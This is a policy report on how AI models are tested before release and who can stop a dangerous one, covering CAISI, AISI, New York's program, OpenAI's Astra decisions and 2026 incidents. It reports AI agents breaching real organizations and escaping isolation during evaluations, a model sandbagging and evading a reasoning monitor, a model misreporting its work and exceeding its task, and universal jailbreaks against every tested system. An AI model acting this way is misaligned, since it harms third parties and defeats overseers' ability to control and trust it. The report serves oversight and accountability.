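After the test, the company can describe it in its system card, and the center can publish its own assessment or publish nothing. Neither has to report a pass or a fail, because there is no pass mark. The sentence "CAISI tested this model before release" would be true whether the testers were reassured or alarmed.

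By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. NIST does not make clear how many took place before a model's release. The number is evidence that companies cooperate and that the staff have had practice, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the staff tested the models or what they found.

### CAISSI's leadership, budget and silence

The center has had three names in about three years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The change affected the center's work less than his language suggested. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the center was still testing models for much the same dangers. By October 2026 it had its present name, which uses President Trump's preferred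 term for AI.

The center's changes of director probably did more harm. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run the center. He held the job for four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was running the center as acting director.

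The worry about Burns had some basis, since a tester shouldn't favor a former employer, but he had already sold or surrendered his stake. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so an administration that excludes these people will have few candidates left.

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If it spread 40 evaluations evenly over the 20 months after its first agreements, it did 24 a year. Its entire budget would provide only about $420,000 for each, and it also has to pay for research and standards.

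The center stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, though testing continued in private. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to halt publication while the administration implemented a new executive order. White House officials also told it to remove the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

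The instruction sounded temporary, but it was still in effect after August 1, the main deadline in the order. Members of Congress started asking about the missing reports that month, and in November AP reported that the center was still not publishing its research. Scale's DualChem benchmark came out in October under a research agreement with the center, but a company published it, and a set of questions doesn't replace the center's own verdict on a model.

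Before June, a hospital could sometimes compare a company's account of a model with the government's. The halt removed that check. If a system card now reports that federal testers found nothing serious, the hospital cannot tell whether the testers agreed completely or raised an objection that the company left out.

OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, has lobbied to strengthen it. In June, OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs praised the staff's testing as sophisticated. OpenAI may sincerely value good testers, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a civilian agency it knows over security officials who might slow a launch. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House, also worried about delay and warned that overzealous testing by any agency could hold back innovation.

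### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

The order that prompted the halt gave security agencies the leading role in testing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It calls for classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

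The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme around those tests. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention the center. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defenses before everyone else gets the model.

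"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could offer three days. In May, Trump decided not to sign an earlier draft, obtained by Gizmodo, that allowed up to 90 days before wider release. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not at wider release. Suppose a developer gives a model to officials on March 1, trusted partners on March 31 and the public on May 1. If officials keep their access throughout, they have 61 days with the model before the public gets it.

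The order's threshold concerns only hacking. A model that was bad at hacking but could help an amateur grow a virus would not count as covered, though CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements with the companies.

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been finished by its deadline. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Companies sent representatives to Washington the next day to look at the text. Forlini (2026) called what they saw a "current draft", so officials may still have been willing to change it.

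Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House planned to give the details only to companies taking part. People briefed on the August 4 meetings told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

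The government can test an open model after release without asking anyone, but the developer can't take back the copies if the test goes badly. A test before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can withdraw or put behind a better filter.

Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition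 seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had also sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, complained to AP that officials were still not explaining such decisions in public. The lawsuit may have produced a copy since then, which is worth checking before relying on the framework.

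Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is less reason to keep the rules of the scheme secret. If the NSA published its hacking exercises, developers could train on them, and hostile governments would learn which weaknesses worry American officials. Publishing how many days the testers had, or whether the company could block a report, would not help a model pass a classified test. NHTSA publishes the speed of its crash test and the pass mark, and each manufacturer still has to build a car that passes.

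### Testers who report to the White House

In October the technology news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (summarized in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. Two former officials later told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, but the two accounts are consistent, so the basic fact is probably right.

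Moving closer to the president could help the center. AP reports an argument that it might gain prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. If testers discover on a Friday that a model due out on Monday can break into water utilities, a call to someone who works near the president may do more good than a memo that has to pass through two layers of another department.

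The same people want the United States to lead the world in AI, and they could ask the testers to soften a finding that might embarrass an American company. Critics told AP that CAISI's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Political pressure could also make a finding harsher. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. If CAISI now published a harsh report on an Anthropic model, readers would have some reason to wonder whether the dispute had influenced it.

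Under the current arrangement, the president's staff may be well informed, but the public gets almost nothing from the tests. The center could brief the staff as soon as it found something and still publish an unclassified summary on launch day. The president would get the warning in time, and outsiders could compare the summary with the system card.

### AISI's access and its findings on safeguards

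Britain's institute has more money, about $80 million a year judging by AP's comparison, and has kept publishing. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Some developers were reportedly slow to give it the access they had promised in 2023, but it now regularly gets models before launch.

AISI's most useful finding about safeguards comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, summarized in UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets around a model's safety rules across many different requests, rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The strength of the protection varied between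 companies.

If finding a universal jailbreak takes several hours of expert work, most casual troublemakers would fail. But a well-funded group can easily pay for that work, and once one person has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

The 40-fold figure also depends on how many searches went into it, because finding a jailbreak takes luck as well as skill. If success came at random and AISI made one search on each of two equally well-protected models, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. Several searches per model would make the improvement much more certain. The finding that every system was vulnerable doesn't depend on this luck, since the testers broke through each one's safeguards.

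If experts can remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon, the model without them is a fair guide to what a determined attacker would have. Tests on that version are therefore relevant, even though a company may object that they are unrealistic because its customers only get the version with safeguards.

The same report found no sign of harmful spontaneous behavior in the models it covered. Eight months later, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI tests. A reassuring finding about behavior can quickly go out of date as models change, and a dangerous-capability test can itself do damage if the tester doesn't contain it.

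Testers can also miss bad behavior if they check only whether the model finished its task. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking won't notice a serious mistake the agent made along the way. In a hacking exercise, such a tester might record a success without noticing that the model had also attacked someone outside the exercise.

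### Three completions in ten attempts

In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on a simulated attack on a company network. The model had to complete all of the attack's many steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good, but ten attempts are too few to show that. Let $p$ be the model's true chance of completing the attack on any one attempt. The low end of the exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which three or more completions in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

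$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

This gives about 7%. The high end is the value at which three or fewer completions would happen only 2.5% of the time, and it comes to about 65%. The same method gives these ranges:

| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 7 to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (the newer version) | 26 to 88% |
| 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% |

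The ranges for the two versions overlap widely, but overlap alone does not settle the comparison. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever version made them, the newer version would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and Anthropic presumably trained it to be, but this test adds only a little evidence that it is. AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

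The three completions show that the model could complete a long attack under those conditions, although one would have been enough to show this, provided the test worked properly. They also show that success was not extremely rare. Even at a success rate of 7%, the bottom of the range, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

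If the model had failed all ten times, a company might have announced that the model could not carry out the attack. But as the table shows, a model that succeeds three times in ten on average could still fail all ten attempts. A small government test is therefore much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, so a buyer should take a bad result seriously and give a clean one much less weight.

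The intervals also account only for chance differences between attempts on this one network. On a second network with different software, the model might complete the attack every time, or never. Estimating how often the model could break into companies in general would require results from many networks.

By December, AISI had a harder exercise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the exercise, and said that it "was solved the first time we used it".

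If that means one attempt, the last row of the table applies, and the result is compatible with almost any success rate, though it still proves that the model can do it. AISI also saw both models carry out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. A completion count would not have shown this, and it may matter more, because a model that can find new methods is less limited by what its training data covered.

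AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models probably have abilities that the exercise did not bring out. That is a sound reading of what they can do on an undefended network. But the simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. A real company might notice the intruder and disconnect the machine before the attack finished. So the test doesn't give a minimum for how often the public version of either model would succeed against a well-run bank. The simulation is closer to a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night.

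AISI can now learn little more from Zero Energy about those two models, though it plans to use its tests on other companies' models. If each new exercise takes five months to build and the best model solves it at once, the institute will keep running out of tests that are hard enough. That would be expensive even for AISI, and CAISI, with an eighth of the money, would find it difficult to keep up unless it borrowed exercises from others.

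### New York's tests without permission

New York has started an AI testing program that doesn't need a developer's agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on November 10, 2026, and Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes it as the country's first state-run program of its kind. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will do the testing. More than 80 scientists will contribute, with computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private bodies.

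The researchers will look at whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, a co-chair, also wants to study how to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them.

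The center is well funded by the standards of public testing. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) reports that it was founded in January with $25 million from the state and a $30 million gift from donors led by the Binghamton graduate Tom Secunda. The $55 million total is five and a half times CAISI's annual budget, but it is seed money rather than a yearly grant and will also pay for research on the beneficial uses of AI.

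The New York center's main weakness is limited access. Engadget points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. It will presumably test models after launch, with their safeguards on, as an ordinary customer would. If the imaginary chatbot company released its virology model on a Monday, the center's scientists could start testing it that day, but they could not warn anyone beforehand. They also could not test the model without its filter unless they found a way around it.

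From January 2027 the RAISE Act will give them more company reports to read, but no unreleased models.

Without an agreement, New York's researchers have no early access to lose by being blunt, and no company has a contractual right to edit or delay their findings. Other scientists can buy the same access and repeat the work, which nobody outside government can do with a classified test. State officials could still put pressure on a center they helped fund, and Hochul has made AI safety one of her political causes, so the center should publish its methods along with its results.

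New York could show a hospital how the product on sale behaves, while CAISSI or AISI could find out what the model can do without its filters before anyone else outside the company has access to it. In December 2026 AISI was publishing some of its findings and CAISSI had not resumed publishing its assessments, so an American hospital could learn more about an American model from the British government than from the US federal government.

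## Finding out what follows when a test shows danger

When a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer's own executives usually decide what happens next. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had given its highest rating for hacking ability, and later that month it shelved the model's planned successor. No public body had to approve either decision.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

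OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads them and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The executives appoint the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without waiting for its advice.

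OpenAI's board can overrule them. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured agreements that let the committee require safeguards or halt a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

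The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is evidence of restraint, but it came out in a lawsuit, and outsiders still know little about when the committee stepped in or why. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that his committee of part-time directors had its own staff for this work.

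### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

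OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team that same month and gave its duties to other groups. AI-generated entries need confirmation, but a buyer could reasonably ask who now writes the two reports.

By September 1 OpenAI had settled on the Critical rating. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents strong but mixed evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from training, so it built a new set from recent ones, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a copy that turned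 out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges and Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the higher rating could have cited these findings, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the higher rating, which brought extra work and delay. The choice was also partly in its interests, because a reputation for hacking skill can attract security customers.

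The framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gave no figure for how much risk could remain. The Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. OpenAI published only a summary of the safeguards report, partly because the details could help attackers.

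According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. A persistent attacker would probably still get past the refusals, but would then face other safeguards, including filters, monitoring of the model's actions and stricter limits on suspicious accounts.

OpenAI told Astra to do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. It published that finding and released Astra, reasoning that the model had evaded the monitors only when told to and was better behaved than Sol overall.

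Astra behaved better than Sol on one test and worse on another. OpenAI built the first from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to that summer's Hugging Face break-in. Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the results of the second, which AISI ran before the release. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards, and AISI noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. Still, a company can train a model out of the behavior that caused one accident and leave a similar behavior in place. On September 9 OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed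 failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI launched the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking functions. OpenAI also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

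Nobody outside the company had clear power to overrule the decision. The White House's testing scheme is voluntary, and AISI can only advise. The two attorneys general might have gone to court. Their agreements with OpenAI require directors to consider only its mission in safety decisions, so the attorneys general would have had to show within a few weeks that the directors had also considered profit.

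### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model gave up less readily when a task became hard. That probably made it more useful and more likely to exceed the limits set for it.

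OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a dangerous ability but held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. This makes some sense, because a filter can block a request to attack a bank but can't easily correct a model that misreports its own work. However, the framework's thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, so an outsider could not have used them to predict that OpenAI would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

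The two cases show that a company will sometimes delay or give up a launch without a legal order. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the shelving rare for a major developer, so there are few examples to learn from. OpenAI had a 25-day-old flagship to sell in the meantime and was under heavy scrutiny after a bad summer. A company running out of money, or six months behind a rival, would have much more to lose by waiting. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause because it did not want to stop while competitors went on.

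The public also knows about the shelving because OpenAI talked about it. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press reports do not name. A less candid company could have released the model and left those two results out of the system card. Outsiders might eventually have noticed the behavior, but customers would already have been relying on the model.

### The incidents of summer 2026

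While companies were testing models for danger, some of the models reached real systems without permission. The dates for the cases below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Anadolu Agency, and Mint, in that order.

| What happened | When | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16; OpenAI identified its own models on July 21 | 8 days after the attack ended |
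| Anthropic models under evaluation breached three organizations | From April | Anthropic, July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to be offline | September 20 | OpenAI, September 25 | 5 days |

OpenAI also disclosed that its systems had interacted improperly with American and Australian government websites, and one of its models had accessed an Australian health system database. Not For Private Gain lists Meta among the developers whose models got into other organizations' systems. Models also attacked real targets during government tests run by AISI.

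The Hugging Face case was the largest. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after the victim went public. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The agents had been communicating since May 12, ten weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. On June 27 OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. The group is a critic of OpenAI and wrote with hindsight, but much of this timeline comes from disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers.

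OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. Anthropic said in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September 20 incident, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of this work.

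The September case is a small test of a promise OpenAI made in August. If monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI would page staff, who should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On September 20 the alert came after 15 minutes, well within OpenAI's target, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, the staff took more than four times as long as the rule allowed. The rule did not apply to lesser alerts, but if this was one, it is unclear why an agent that had escaped onto the internet didn't set off the more serious kind.

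### Rules for the tests themselves

Testing a model for dangerous hacking is riskier than ordinary use, because testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack something. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which would mean that its customers had a better-contained system than its testers did. Until the summer, nobody had written down how to contain AI agents during such tests. More testing is therefore not automatically safer, and a good test report should explain how the testers contained the model.

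On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA summarizes them. They concern a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that follows a hacker's orders falls outside the definition. The practices cover five stages:

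- *Preparation.* Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, test the controls before relying on them, and have outsiders assess them.
- *Detection.* Define in advance what each agent may do, plant decoys that reveal when one has strayed, and try to fool the monitors.
- *Response.* Have a shutdown policy for unintended activity and for failures of the monitors, and preserve the evidence.
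- *Recovery.* Check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.
- *Reporting.* Meet any legal duty to report, share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

Much of this addresses what went wrong in July. A shutdown policy might have led to a different decision on June 27. Under the request to report near misses, officials might also have learned of the agents' messages in May, but only if OpenAI had recognized them as a near miss. OpenAI did not understand the messages' significance at the time.

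Under the practices, companies still make the important decision themselves. Training and testing should start or resume only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and no agency can penalize a company for being satisfied too easily. Sharing with CAISSI is optional. California's deadlines for reporting incidents are binding but cover a narrower set of events. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

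### General laws that can reach a promise

A voluntary promise can still get a company into legal trouble, because several older laws punish false statements or careless conduct in any industry.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must show | Main limit for AI promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The commission | A material statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually no fine for a first violation |
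| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general, and often customers | Much the same, with differences between states | Depends on the state |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Usually a material falsehood that the company knew about or recklessly ignored | Protects investors, not the public |
| Negligence | People the company has harmed | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that resulted | Comes after the harm, and courts often exclude purely financial losses |
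| Government contracts | The agency that bought the product | A broken contract term, or a knowingly false claim for payment | The promise has to matter to the contract |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Mainly the Competition and Markets Authority | A misleading practice likely to affect an average consumer's decision | Protects consumers, not hospitals |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most likely to act. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. An inquiry is not an accusation, but the FTC can demand internal documents, which no outsider checking a voluntary promise can do. If the FTC wins a deception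 case, it usually gets an order to stop the deception, and the company pays large penalties only if it breaks that order.

State attorneys general can sometimes ask for money sooner. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misled customer separately. With a million customers, the theoretical maximum is $2.5 billion. A judge would almost certainly award far less, but that is still a bigger threat than the $1 million per violation in the state's frontier AI law. As the OpenAI agreements show, an attorney general can also turn a company's promises into terms of a deal when the company needs the attorney general's consent.

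Securities law will matter more to OpenAI if it sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Lawyers may therefore check a safety claim much more closely for a prospectus than for a blog post.

In a negligence case, a published promise may help show what a careful developer would have done. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, the family could point out that the developer had promised to monitor its agents but had switched the monitor off. They would still have to prove that the monitor would have prevented the death.

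A buyer with bargaining power can avoid some of these difficulties by putting the promise in the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a federal supplier that knowingly makes a false claim to get paid is liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can bring such a case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so the people most likely to know about a broken promise have a reason to report it. A British hospital, which is not a consumer, would also rely on its contract or on the ordinary law of misrepresentation.

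### One promise as a deception claim

The *Preparedness Framework* contains an unusually firm promise that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra received the Critical rating on September 1, 2026, and Not For Private Gain reported that month that OpenAI had not updated the April 2025 text. A claim that OpenAI had deceived its customers would have to satisfy the three elements in the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*.

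The first is a representation. "Halt further development" is a plain statement in a public document. Few people read that document, but few people read privacy policies either, and the FTC has often brought cases over promises in those. The sentence about updating the framework is much weaker, because OpenAI only said what it expected. It would be deceptive if OpenAI didn't actually expect that, and proving this would probably require internal emails.

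The second element is that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI did not do what it had led people to expect. Some Astra training and testing continued after August 7 under stricter controls, and the large run for future versions restarted on August 28. A critic would say that OpenAI had promised to stop until it had specified its safeguards, but was inventing them as it went along. OpenAI could answer that it had paused the work that fell short, that it published its new controls in August, and that the framework does not require it to specify them in any particular place. It had also not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. These are decent answers, and the claim would most likely fail on this element.

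The third is materiality, which means that the statement would probably affect a consumer's decision. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, even though someone who uses ChatGPT to plan holidays has probably never seen page 6 of a 21-page policy. The agency does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

A false statement of fact would make a much easier case. If a company wrote that outside biologists had tested its model for a week when they had tested it for only an afternoon, the parties would have little to dispute except the records.

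### Why a vaguer promise is safer for the company

Vague wording protects a company from a deception claim, as it does under California's frontier law. American courts often treat vague corporate optimism as puffery that no reasonable person would rely on. Under the British regulations of 2008, which the 2024 act replaced, breaking a code of conduct could count as misleading only if the commitment was "firm and capable of being verified" and not merely aspirational.

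The law therefore creates the most risk for companies that make the promises most useful to outsiders. A company that publishes a two-page statement of its values risks almost nothing and may get nearly as much public credit.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and a European code, and said its older framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older one. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level, and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input where the older one promised to work with outside evaluators. California can penalize OpenAI for failing to follow the new framework. There is an innocent explanation for the differences, since a document written to satisfy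 a law will naturally cover what that law requires, but the stronger promises are still harder to enforce.

Lawyers have noticed the risk. WilmerHale's client alert of November 17, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their commitments match what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Checking for consistency is good for everyone, because it leaves a company with fewer false statements to defend. The advice to think carefully will probably lead some companies to promise less, or to promise the same things in softer words.

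WilmerHale expects the new Congress to use hearings and subpoenas to ask frontier developers how they test their models and decide how people may use them. A subpoena can reveal what executives knew when they approved a release, though it can't make a vague promise precise. A deception case would need evidence of what they knew, which a system card rarely contains.

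## Deciding whether voluntary evaluation is enough

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to make safety rules for frontier models mandatory. Three months earlier, President Trump had ruled out any mandatory license for them. Whether someone works for a company or a government is therefore a poor guide to what they think of voluntary testing. Many of the people who disagree about it start from the same fact, that the tests are weak.

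### Weak tests as an argument for both sides

Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants lawmakers to settle what an AI audit would measure before they require one. He assumes that a law needs a definite standard and that AI doesn't have one yet. Keith reports that Schruers suggests borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization so that companies could document their compliance objectively. The history of SWE-bench Verified partly supports him. If Congress had written that benchmark into a statute in 2024, companies would have been held to a test with broken questions two years later.

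Andrew Strait shared the premise but wanted legislation. In 2024 he was associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which reviewed the research on AI evaluation and spoke to experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute found that developers could game benchmarks and red-teaming, and that laboratory tests gave only partial information. Strait warned policymakers not to base decisions on evaluations alone. The institute wanted regulators to be able to scrutinize models and perhaps block releases that looked unsafe.

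Schruers's objection is a good one against a law that fixes a test and a pass mark. It is much weaker against a law that makes companies keep records, report their results truthfully or let officials see a model, because none of those duties depends on a good benchmark.

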